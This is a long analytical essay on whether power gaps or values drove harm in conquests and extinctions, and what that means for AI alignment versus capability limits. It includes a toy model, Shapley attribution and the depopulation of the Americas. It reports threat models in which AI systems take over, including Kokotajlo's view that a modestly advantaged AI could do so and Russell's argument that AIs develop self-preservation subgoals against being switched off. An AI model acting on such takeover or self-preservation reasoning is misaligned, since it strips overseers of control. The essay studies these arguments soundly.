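# Power gap or values: what caused the harm when stronger agents met weaker ones, and what this implies for AI

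## The comparisons with animals and colonised peoples, and the premise they leave out

Arguments about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence often rest on comparisons with what happened to other animals and to colonised peoples. Humans became more capable than every other species, and many of those species now survive only where humans let them. Small European expeditions took over societies that had ruled themselves for centuries. People who worry about AI expect all of humanity to lose such an encounter if someone builds a *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion.

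In both histories, the stronger side had more power, and it also wanted things that came at the weaker side's expense or cared little what happened to the weaker side. Either fact might explain the harm, or the harm might have needed both. If the stronger side's values caused the harm, the natural AI policy is to build systems with good values. If its power caused the harm, good values may not be enough, or may not last, and the natural policy is to keep any AI system from becoming that powerful.

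### The gorilla problem and the conquistadors

The best-known animal comparison is what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the gorilla problem. A Cato Institute review of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) quotes him describing it as the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas have no future except the one humans allow them, and Russell wants to know how humans could avoid the same position. In the book, he describes the task as keeping absolute power over machines that are more powerful than their makers. He still uses the image, including in The Diary Of CEO's December 2025 interview, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

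Russell (2022) spelled out the reasoning in *If We Succeed*. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans will have to retain power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This argument has no premise about what the machines want, which Russell discusses separately. He expects catastrophe to come from fixed objectives that people specify badly and put into the machines, and he sees no need to suppose that a machine would spontaneously develop goals of its own.

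The most careful version of the colonial comparison is an essay by Kokotajlo (2020) for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It examines three conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to face an Aztec empire of several million. By the final assault on its capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. His opponents also had gunpowder, in some battles more than he did, and he had no help from plague or civil war.

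Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of this and the invaders' strategic and diplomatic cunning, learned from earlier conquests, explains the rest. He concludes that an AI system with few resources and only a modest edge over its rivals might take over the world more easily than people suppose. He says he is not a historian. He also changed his mind about disease. He first added a caveat that the lesson held only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

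Even if Kokotajlo is right, his lesson is about how large an advantage a conqueror needs. The essay takes as given that all three men had already decided to conquer something. In one of its thought experiments, Cortés gives his equipment to 500 local warriors, trains them to use it and leaves. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards had some further skill. Perhaps they did, but the warriors might also have had no wish to rule Mexico, and the thought experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

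### Two arguments side by side

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named the animal comparison the "second species" argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, warns that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth if AI systems outgrow human control and "don't want to obey us". His full argument makes that condition an explicit premise. He defends four claims: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; (3) their goals will be misaligned with human ones; and (4) such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. In his conclusion, he is most confident in the first claim, followed by the fourth, third and second. He also attributes human success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence.

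The second species argument usually circulates in a shorter version. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) lists it next to the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". Here are the two arguments with their steps matched up.

| Step | Second species | Competent non-aligned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities | Humans will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously |
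| What the AI wants | (no premise) | Humans won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare |
| What the AI can do | AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to those of humans | The systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals |
| Link to the conclusion | Any species with superior abilities will become dominant in the same way | (follows from the steps above) |
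| Conclusion | AI will dominate humans | AIs will control the future and direct it against long-run human welfare |

The argument on the left goes from superior ability to domination without any premise about goals. It also stops at domination, which isn't necessarily harmful. A longer version, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), does go on to harm, concluding that once a more capable species appears, humans lose control of the future "and the future will lose most of its value". The loss of control might follow from ability alone, but the loss of value can't, because it depends on what the new species does with its control.

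The longer version does hint at the missing premise. Its evidence for human dominance is that human desires tend to prevail in any *conflict* between humans and other animals over the use of land. This assumes that the two sides want incompatible things, and ability only determines who wins. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more explicit in a 2017 blog post that AI Impacts quotes, where he wrote that two species will have conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it.

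Leaving out the premise that the stronger party has conflicting wants weakens the argument as an inference from history, though a defender could say that any second species would obviously have wants of its own. In the conquests and extinctions that people cite, the powerful party also had conflicting wants, so these cases can't show what power does without them. On this point, AI Impacts lists the counterargument that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who likes the argument, compresses it into one premise (AIs would be like a more powerful second species) and one conclusion ("That's scary"), and concedes that this is "very far from airtight logic". This short version may be fine as a way to get a listener's attention.

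AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024) includes the premise these comparisons leave out, that AI systems will have bad goals, and gives three reasons to expect it. First, nobody can write down the goals of any human being, and small departures from those goals may produce intense conflict. Second, dangerous goals are easy to find and profitable for a while, as with a system whose only objective is to raise one company's revenue. Third, developers have no reliable way to give a system a particular goal, so training may produce a different goal from the one they intended.

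None of this shows how bad the AI's goals would be. According to the same page, humans already want different things, and an imperfectly trained AI's goals might still fall well within that range. The page's overall assessment of the argument is "suggestive but not watertight".

### Terms

The *capability gap*, or power gap, is how much better one party is than another at getting what it wants against the other's resistance. This is close to Russell's definition of power, applied to two parties at once. The gap includes differences in weapons, organisation and persuasion as well as intelligence. Cortés's allies, for example, widened the gap in his favour.

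A *value difference* is any difference in what two parties want or care about. Three kinds matter here. *Hostility* means wanting the other party to be worse off, as an end in itself. *Goal conflict* means wanting something, such as land, that one can get only at the other party's expense. *Indifference* means giving the other party's welfare no weight.

Goal conflict can occur alongside hostility, indifference or even care. A settler who wants a valley is in goal conflict with the people who live there, but he may hate them, not think about them, or care about them a good deal and still take it. To separate the attitude from the conflict, the *weight of care* (w) measures how much the stronger party counts a unit of loss to the weaker one against a unit of its own gain. It is negative for hostility and zero for indifference. The *threshold of care* (w\*) is the smallest weight at which the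 stronger party refrains from a given harm. If the settler would gain 10 by taking the valley, the inhabitants would lose 100, and nothing else restrains him, he leaves it alone only when w is at least 0.1.

The standard division of remedies comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes "motivation selection", which shapes what an AI system wants to do, from "capability control", which limits what it can do. Motivation selection includes methods such as writing rules or goals directly into the system, giving it only modest ambitions, and having it work out for itself what humans would want on reflection. Capability control includes confining the system, deliberately handicapping it, and installing tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves. *Alignment* here means motivation selection, or giving an AI system goals and concerns that fit human welfare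 and intentions. *Capability limits* are measures that keep an AI system from gaining decisive power, whatever its values. This term is slightly broader than capability control because it also includes decisions not to build certain systems.

### Three readings of the same history

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the comparisons fail because they leave out motives. As he restates them, humans domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so a very smart AI would do the same to everyone. He objects that this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process that combined reasoning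 with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources, but he thinks engineers need not build that desire into an AI.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same case from biology. They write that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador take this to suggest that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. LeCun's view has changed little since. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says of research systems that may become better than scientists at their own work, "we will still be their boss." His reason is that people use these tools to help themselves and will keep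 directing them, which assumes that the tools will keep accepting direction.

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) answers both camps. He accepts that intelligence and final goals are independent, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis and which is very nearly Pinker's premise. But Russell thinks that whatever objective a machine has, it will develop the subgoals of preserving itself and acquiring resources, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Both sides therefore agree that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, but disagree about whether almost any goal, pursued competently enough, gives it a reason to take control.

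Pinker also replies that a system smart enough to take over the world would be smart enough not to misread its instructions so grossly. I think his own distinction between beliefs and desires undermines this reply, because a machine can understand that people object and still have no desire to stop. Russell's claim about "any objective" also goes too far. AI Impacts notes that some goals produce very constrained behaviour, though it doubts that anyone would find them useful enough to build. It also notes that horses are useful agents without being zealous ones.

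On the second reading, indifference combined with great power is enough to cause harm. Bostrom's classic 2014 statement of this view, which AI Impacts reproduces, is that human beings consist of useful resources, such as conveniently located atoms, and depend on many more to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this idea. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to end up with strange preferences that nobody chose, and to kill people without malice, because people are in the way or made of something useful. They attribute the danger to the system's values, but since they believe nobody knows how to align such a system, they propose limiting capability through an international halt to building one.

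Russell's recent position also draws on both families. He told Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that companies should have to prove that a superintelligent system is safe and benefits people, though he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. Such a rule would hold capability back until companies had demonstrated alignment.

The third reading is that the imbalance of power itself is to blame. Even if the stronger party is kind today, its values may drift, and the weaker party will then have no way to correct it, because the ability to influence a strong party against its will is itself a form of power. On this view, a lasting guarantee of good treatment is the same thing as a wide distribution of power. The obvious reply is that unequal power has sometimes coincided with relative peace, as in the two decades or so after the Cold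 War, and that the dominant party's beliefs made the difference.

The worry about imbalance applies to people as well as machines. AI Impacts includes a separate argument that humans who broadly agree now might, given much more power, choose futures that the rest would find catastrophic. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and treats the thesis of extinction by AI as an ideological distraction from the extreme concentration of computing power in a few companies.

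The three readings lead to different expectations about the past. If Pinker, LeCun and Zador are right, a stronger party with no drive to dominate should have done little damage, however large the gap. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there should be cases of terrible harm where nobody wished the victims ill. If the imbalance itself causes the harm, harm should grow with the gap even when the stronger side's values stay the same, and well-meaning rulers should tend to get worse the longer nobody can check them. Historians can look for *natural experiments*, where one suspected cause changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

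## How to divide a harm between two causes that act together

A natural experiment can show that one cause made a difference. People who argue about conquest and extinction usually also want to know how much of the harm came from the power gap and how much from the stronger side's values. When two causes act together, this question can have several correct answers, depending on what you compare the event with.

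### A model of the decision to harm

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers that nobody has fitted to historical data. It describes a single decision by a stronger party that knows what will happen. The stronger party harms the weaker one if

G − C > w · L

Here G is the stronger party's gain from the harmful option over its best option that spares the weaker party. C is the cost of overcoming resistance, L is the weaker party's loss, and w is the weight of care. The left side is the net gain from doing harm, and the right side is how much the stronger party minds doing it. Setting the two sides equal gives the threshold of care:

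w\* = (G − C) / L

For the settler who wants the valley, G is 10 and L is 100, as before. The capability gap changes C, what he loses by overcoming the inhabitants. C is 40 if they can fight nearly as well as he can, and 2 if he has much better weapons or many more allies. His threshold of care is (10 − 40)/100 = −0.3 when the gap is small and (10 − 2)/100 = 0.08 when it is large.

| Settler's weight of care | Small gap (C = 40, w\* = −0.3) | Large gap (C = 2, w\* = 0.08) |
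|---|---|---|
| w = −0.5 (hostile) | harm | harm |
| w = 0 (indifferent) | no harm | harm |
| w = 0.1 (some care) | no harm | no harm |

The indifferent settler takes the valley only if it is worth more to him than he would lose in a fight, so the power gap alone determines what he does. The settler who cares somewhat about the inhabitants could make a net gain of 8 when the gap is large, but he counts their loss as 10 and leaves them alone at either gap. The hostile settler counts their loss as a benefit of 50, which outweighs his net loss of 30 when the gap is small. Power still matters to him, because he too would stay away if resistance made him lose 60 or more.

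Researchers would conclude that power causes harm if they studied only indifferent settlers, and that values do if they studied only powerful ones. Both conclusions would be right for the cases studied.

### More capability can raise or lower the threshold

So far, a larger power gap has only reduced the damage that resistance does to the stronger side, which always raises the threshold. Once resistance does no damage, the threshold is G/L, or 0.1 for the settler, and any further capability can change it only by changing his gain or the inhabitants' loss.

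His gain can rise if he learns to build dams. Suppose a reservoir in the valley is worth 60 more to him than anything he could do without flooding it. With L = 100 and C = 0, the threshold rises to 0.6, so a settler who gave the inhabitants' losses half the weight of his own gains would still flood the valley. With larger projects, he gives up more by sparing people, so he must care more about them to do it.

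His gain, G, can also fall, because it measures how much better the harmful option is for him than the best harmless one. Suppose he instead finds a cheap way to irrigate the empty plain next door, so that the valley is worth only 5 more to him than the plain. The threshold falls to 0.05. A settler with a weight of care of 0.06 would have taken the valley in the original large-gap case, where the threshold was 0.08, but now he spares it, although he is more capable and cares no more than before.

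This helps only people whose stronger neighbour cares about them at least a little. An indifferent party does harm for any net gain, so an alternative that is almost as good for it protects its victims only if the losses it would suffer in a fight make up the difference. A hostile party may do harm even at a loss to itself.

The threshold also depends on the harm. If the settler also gained 10 by fencing off the inhabitants' pasture, but they lost only 20, he would need a weight of care of 0.5 to hold back (again with C = 0). The settler whose weight is 0.1 would leave the people in their valley but take their pasture. A single act of restraint therefore isn't enough to determine a party's weight of care, and we can't assume that someone who refrains from killing will refrain from other harms.

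How high the threshold would be for a superintelligence depends on which of these effects is larger, and the formula alone can't settle that.

### Shapley shares

The standard method for dividing a joint result among contributors comes from game theory. The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each one changes the result on arrival, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) surveys several attempts to measure causal responsibility this way. For two causes, the formula is short:

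gap's share = ½ [v(gap) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(values)]

Here v(neither) is the harm when the gap and the values are both at a reference level, v(gap) is the harm when only the gap is at its actual level, and so on. The share for values has the same form with the labels swapped. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the general version and notes that the shares always add up to the total. A cause that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the dummy or null player property.

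Suppose the indifferent settler with the large gap has taken the valley, causing a harm of 100. We compare him with a settler who has some care (w = 0.1) and a small gap, and who does nothing. Changing only the gap or only the values produces no harm, but changing both produces 100. Whichever we change second therefore adds the full 100. Averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 50.

Now suppose the hostile settler took the valley, with the same reference as before. Changing the values alone produces the harm, and changing the gap alone does not. The values therefore get 100 and the gap gets 0, whichever is changed first.

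The shares also change when the event stays the same and only the reference changes, so the difference between hostility and indifference can't fully explain them.

| What happened | Compared with | Gap's share | Values' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent settler, large gap | w = 0.1, C = 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Indifferent settler, large gap | w = 0.05, C = 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Indifferent settler, large gap | w = 0.1, C = 8 | 0 | 100 |
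| Hostile settler, large gap | w = 0.1, C = 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Hostile settler, large gap | w = 0, C = 40 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, the reference is a settler who cares only slightly. With the large power gap, he would also have taken the valley, so indifference didn't change the outcome and the whole harm is attributed to the gap. In the third row, the reference is a settler with some care and a moderate advantage. An indifferent settler would have attacked even with that moderate advantage, so the extra power didn't change the outcome and the whole harm is attributed to values. Although the first three rows describe the same settler making the same decision, anyone who wants to blame either cause entirely can choose a reference that does so.

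Researchers who use Shapley values to explain the outputs of machine-learning models have run into the same problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the version with a fixed reference is highly sensitive to the choice of reference, and that data in tables rarely have a neutral one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that researchers set up the calculation in many ways, with very different results. In their view, this makes the proof that people often cite to defend the Shapley value, that it is the only method with certain attractive properties, meaningless.

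The method may work better in court. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose it for dividing a victim's loss among several wrongdoers. A court can compare what each wrongdoer did with what the law required, but historians have no agreed standard. If they compare a conqueror with a decent person, his values will tend to look important. If they compare him with his contemporaries, who were perhaps just as callous but had fewer ships, they will attribute all the harm to the power gap. Either comparison may be reasonable, but a writer who says "it was mostly power" should say whom they are comparing the conqueror with.

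Shapley shares also don't show whether removing one cause would have prevented the harm. The shares are 50 and 50 in both the first and last rows. In the first row, removing either cause would have saved the inhabitants, because the harm needed both. In the last row, either cause was enough. An indifferent settler with the large gap would have taken the valley, and so would a hostile one with the small gap, so protecting the inhabitants would have required removing both causes.

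A different measure, from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, does separate these cases. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes it as essentially one divided by the smallest number of changes, including a change to the cause itself, that would reverse the outcome. Both causes score 1 in the first row and ½ in the last. These scores don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't serve as shares. That seems an acceptable drawback if the aim is to find out what would have prevented the harm.

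### Bricks, fields and particles

The biologist Richard Lewontin thought that people should stop asking how much each cause contributed in cases like this. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), he criticized the practice of dividing human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. For the same reason, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

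The psychologist Donald Hebb made the same point in a 1958 textbook, where he wrote that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is like asking "how much the width of a field contributes to its area". A field with no width has no area, however long it is, so it makes no sense to say that a field's area is due more to its length than to its width.

Tredoux (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, quotes Hebb's passage to attack it. His one good objection is that length explains every difference in area among rectangles of the same width. He also claims that one can rank the two sides of a single rectangle, so that in a field measuring 3 by 4, the side of 4 contributes more. But adding one unit to the shorter side increases the area by 4, while adding one unit to the longer side increases it by only 3. Lengthening either side by a tenth increases the area by the same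 amount. "Contributes more" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a change. Power and values are even harder to rank, since they don't share a unit of measurement.

Some joint causes each contribute a measurable share of their effect. The philosopher Elliott Sober opens *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988) with a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physicists can say which force matters more because they can calculate each one separately, from its own law and in the same unit. They can then add the forces to find each one's share. If gravity pulls with 3 newtons and electricity with 1 newton in the same direction, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration.

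The settler's motives pass this test, but the harm doesn't. When the gap is large, the hostile settler has a net material gain of 8 and gets 50 from the inhabitants' suffering, so hostility makes up about 86% of his motive. But either motive alone would have been enough to make him act, and the inhabitants would have lost 100 either way. A historian with good letters and diaries might be able to say what a conqueror mainly wanted, but that wouldn't show what share of the deaths his wants caused.

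Tredoux's good objection points to the usual alternative, which is to explain differences across many cases instead of dividing the harm in any single one. Statisticians do this with the *analysis of variance*. They measure how far each case lies from the average and split the total variation into one part associated with each cause and another associated with their interaction. Lewontin mainly argues that this answers a different question, and that the answer is "local", meaning that it depends on which cases are included.

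For example, suppose the settlers have many encounters, half with the small gap and half with the large one. Half the settlers are indifferent and half have some care (w = 0.1), and a settler's care is unrelated to his power. A harm of 100 occurs in a quarter of the encounters. The analysis assigns a third of the variation to the gap, a third to values and a third to their interaction. Now let 90% of the encounters have the large gap and keep everything else the same. Values then account for 82% of the variation, and the gap and the interaction for 9% each. If instead 90% of the settlers are indifferent and the gaps are evenly split, the gap accounts for 82%, even though the settlers follow the same rule in all three cases.

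Lewontin also warned that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. In the first collection, the variance of the harm is 1,875. If every encounter had the large gap, power would no longer vary, but the variance of the harm would rise to 2,500 because the harm would depend entirely on whether the stronger side cared.

He thought researchers should look for the *norm of reaction*, which lists the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. The equivalent here is the table of settlers, which lists an outcome for every combination of power and values. He allowed that the analysis of variance does describe how two causes work in one case, when their effects add, so that changing one cause has the same effect whatever the level of the other. But the effects of power and values in the table of settlers clearly don't add.

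Lewontin's conclusion is still disputed. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, reports general agreement that nobody can divide an individual's trait between genes and environment, but he defends asking how much each contributes to differences in a population. He argues that a cause that operates only under certain conditions is still a cause under those conditions. Doctors know that sugar contributes to diabetes without having tested it in every environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a consensus among philosophers of biology that is closer to Lewontin's view, with several dissenters. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one cause may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, but argues that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this.

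Egeland seems right that a local result can be a real causal result. Historians who find that harm followed when a power gap widened have learned something about the effect of power at the level of care the stronger side had in that case. They should state that level, because the finding doesn't show what the same gap would have done if the stronger side had cared more.

Causes also often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Egeland retells a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues in which a society keeps red-haired children out of school. The genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, even though discrimination causes the low scores. Similarly, a ruler who wants his neighbour's land has a reason to build an army, so across many countries, strength would be correlated with harm partly because ambition produced both. A case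 in which the power gap changed for an unrelated reason is therefore better evidence of the gap's effect than a large number of ordinary wars.

### Three questions about a cause

People who argue about whether power or values "really" caused a harm often mix three questions: whether the factor was necessary, whether it explained the differences between cases, and whether someone could have changed it.

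Necessity concerns a single event. Both the large power gap and the indifference were necessary for the indifferent settler's harm, if he is compared with a settler who has some care and a small advantage. When each factor is enough alone, as in the last row of the table of shares, neither is necessary, though it would be strange to conclude that the harm had no cause. Ferey and Dehez analyse such cases as games of their own in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. Lawyers also use a broader test, NESS, which counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Under this test, the hostile settler's power and his hostility can both be causes, even though neither alone was necessary for the harm. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* compares NESS with the Shapley value and finds that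 both give potential wrongdoers the right incentives, but gives some reasons to prefer the Shapley value.

A factor can be necessary for every harm in a collection of cases and still explain none of the differences in harm between them. If every settler in the collection is indifferent, values don't vary, so the power gap explains all the differences. Yet each harm also required the indifference, and a weight of care of 0.1 would have prevented it.

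Whether someone can change a factor is another separate question. Lewontin's example is heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. He wrote that a simple change in the environment can completely alter a trait even if its heritability is 1.0. Otherwise nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism, diseases in which a genetic defect stops the body from processing some substance properly. A change of diet helps these patients, even though genes may explain who gets sick today.

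The choice between aligning an AI system and limiting its capability depends mainly on which is easier to change, its values or its power. Even if power explained nearly all the differences between conquests, perhaps because conquerors' values were much alike, an AI's values might still be easier to change. Values could also explain most of the differences without anyone knowing how to instil the right ones in a machine. Policymakers can learn from a good historical case what would follow if they changed one of the two factors under similar conditions. Whether they can make that change is an engineering and political question that can't be answered by studying conquests.

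## Sorting the harms by what the stronger side intended

The settler in the model knew what taking the valley would do to the people who lived there, but real conquerors often knew much less. Epidemics probably killed most of the people who died in the Americas in the century after Columbus, and no European of the time understood what caused those diseases. These deaths and the massacres may need different explanations, so it makes sense to sort the harms by what the stronger side intended before asking whether power or values caused them.

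### Four kinds of harm

A stronger party can want a harm, accept it as the price of something else, disregard it, or fail to foresee or prevent it.

| Kind of harm | State of mind of the stronger party | Weight of care (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Aims at the harm, for its own sake or as a means | Negative if for its own sake; otherwise anything below the threshold |
| Accepted | Knows about the harm and minds it, but goes ahead for the gain | Above zero, below the threshold |
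| Disregarded | Knows about it, or could easily find out, and doesn't mind | Zero |
| Unforeseen or unpreventable | Doesn't know about it, or has no way to stop it | Could be anything |

A party wanted a harm if it would have been disappointed had the victims escaped unhurt. A commander who massacres one town to frighten the next would have been disappointed, because he needed the deaths. But he isn't hostile in the sense used here if he would have been just as happy with a surrender. A party can therefore want to harm others solely because their goals conflict.

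Accepted and disregarded harm look the same to the victims. But a stronger party that minds the harm a little will take a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice, while an indifferent one won't.

### The death toll in the Americas

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, estimated the losses because they wanted to explain a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide around 1600. They collected 119 published population estimates for seven regions, made no judgement about which were better, and added them up in every possible combination. The middle result was 60.5 million people in the whole hemisphere in 1492. Too few regional estimates exist for 1600, so for that date they took the median of the published hemisphere-wide figures, which is about six million. The difference is 54.5 million, or 90% of the original population. (Their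 conclusion rounds this to 55 million. The paper's highlights, which New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019) reproduces, put it at 56 million.)

The middle half of their results runs from 39.0 to 72.4 million deaths. This range mostly measures how much earlier scholars disagreed, so it can't reveal a mistake they shared. Their estimates for Mexico alone run from under 3 million people to over 52 million. The figure is strictly a fall in population rather than a count of deaths, so it includes children never born and leaves out people born after 1492 who died before 1600.

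The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci explains in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (2003) that the size of the original population also affects the argument about causes. If the Americas held over 100 million people, the collapse was so steep that only disease seems able to explain it. If they held far fewer, the Spaniards' demands for food and labour weighed more heavily on each person. Scholars' estimates of the population in 1492 therefore affect how much of the blame they assign to the conquerors.

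### War and forced labour

Some of the killing was deliberate. Kokotajlo recounts that Pizarro gained an audience with the Inca emperor by promising that he came in peace, then killed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. Pizarro intended those deaths as a means to control the empire. Such violence can explain only a small part of the deaths because, as Livi Bacci notes, there were too few conquerors to have killed tens of millions of people directly.

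Many Andeans also died in wars between Spaniards. Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro fell out over the emperor's ransom and the city of Cuzco. Morales Cama (2018), in *El virrey Blasco Núñez Vela, los encomenderos y los gastos*, describes a 1538 battle in which 700 of Pizarro's men defeated 500 of Almagro's. According to Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, civil wars were the main cause of population decline in Peru during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Spaniards wanted to beat each other, and for the most part they seem to have disregarded what the fighting did to everyone else.

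The *encomienda* did its damage more slowly. It was a royal grant that entitled a settler, the *encomendero*, to tribute and labour from a group of Indigenous people, whom he was supposed to protect and instruct in Christianity. *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist* (Batchelder and Sanchez, 2012) attributes its destructiveness to the terms of the grant. Early grants usually lasted three to five years, the holder couldn't sell them, and in practice nobody held him responsible for the condition of the people when his grant ended. An encomendero could therefore work people to death and keep the gold they had mined while losing almost nothing, whereas a slave owner who did the same lost part of his own property.

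This complicates the model, because it means an indifferent party may preserve people it expects to need. The encomendero had no such reason to preserve them. *Encomienda or Slavery* (Yeager, 1995) also finds that the Crown's restrictions on inheriting, trading and moving these grants encouraged colonists to use up native labour faster. Some of those restrictions limited the settlers' power but worsened their treatment of the people under them.

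Livi Bacci illustrates how much harm forced labour could do by itself with a calculation for Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Suppose that 3,000 Spaniards lived there in 1502 among 150,000 Taíno, who grew only enough food for themselves, and that each Spaniard consumed as much as three Taíno. Feeding the Spaniards would take the produce of 9,000 Taíno farmers, who would also have to eat. The two groups together would consume 18,000 rations, equal to 12.8% of what the other 141,000 people needed. The Spaniards also sent about 12,000 men to the gold mines, and another 12,000 farmers had to feed them. That raises the burden to 42,000 rations, or 35.9% of what the remaining 117,000 people needed, which he calls completely unbearable.

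With ten times as many Taíno, the same demands would have come to only 2.9%. For Mexico in 1570, with about 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million Indigenous people, he gets 3.7% even when he assumes that Mexican farmers produced no surplus, though in fact they did. He stresses that the model is speculative, but it gives a reason to think forced labour mattered much more on Hispaniola than on the mainland.

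The history of Hispaniola fits this. The Taíno were close to extinction before the first smallpox epidemic reached them in 1518, according to Livi-Bacci, while the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Disease may still have contributed, since Koch and colleagues date an earlier outbreak on the island to 1497. But disease alone is unlikely to explain why one people nearly vanished and another grew.

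### What made the epidemics so deadly

On the mainland, disease was probably the largest cause. Smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50% of Mexico's Indigenous population in 1520. At least eight major diseases reached the Americas, and Koch and colleagues point out that a new disease often kills about 30% of a population with no previous exposure to it. Eight such epidemics in a row would leave about 6% of the original population (0.7⁸). *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion*, published by the Royal Society of Canada, also treats Old World disease as the most plausible cause of Mexico's population decline, which one pair of demographers put at 97%.

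The objection to this account is that the epidemics would have killed fewer people if the Spaniards had left them fed, rested and at home. *Beyond Germs*, a 2015 collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argues that war, enslavement, displacement and the loss of land helped cause epidemics, made them deadlier and slowed recovery. Kelton's chapter argues that colonial violence reduced the Cherokee population more than smallpox did.

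The book gives less direct support for this claim in Mexico and Peru. In her review, *Devastation beyond germs* (2017), the medical geographer Jody Decker notes that most of the book's ten essays concern regions now in the United States, and that the only one on Mexico doesn't directly discuss disease. But scholars who consider disease the main cause accept much of the same mechanism. Koch and colleagues write that forced relocation, slavery and famine probably made the epidemics more lethal, and that the sick often had nobody to nurse them. Batchelder and Sanchez add that mistreatment under the encomienda weakened people's health.

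An epidemic death can therefore belong to more than one of the four kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease would kill 30 people in a village left in peace and 50 in the same village after a year of forced labour. Nobody in 1520 could have prevented the 30 deaths once the disease had arrived. The other 20 deaths required both the disease and the forced labour, so the Spaniards could have prevented them by demanding less work. Koch and colleagues don't attempt this split for the whole hemisphere, so their 54.5 million can't be treated as a count of either unforeseen deaths or murders.

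### The New Laws and the settlers' revolt

By the 1540s, the Spanish Crown could not claim ignorance about forced labour, because clergy had been denouncing it since the early years on Hispaniola. One of these critics, the Dominican friar Bartolomé de Las Casas, had once held an encomienda. His lobbying influenced the New Laws that Charles V issued in 1542, eight years before the Valladolid debate on whether the conquest was just.

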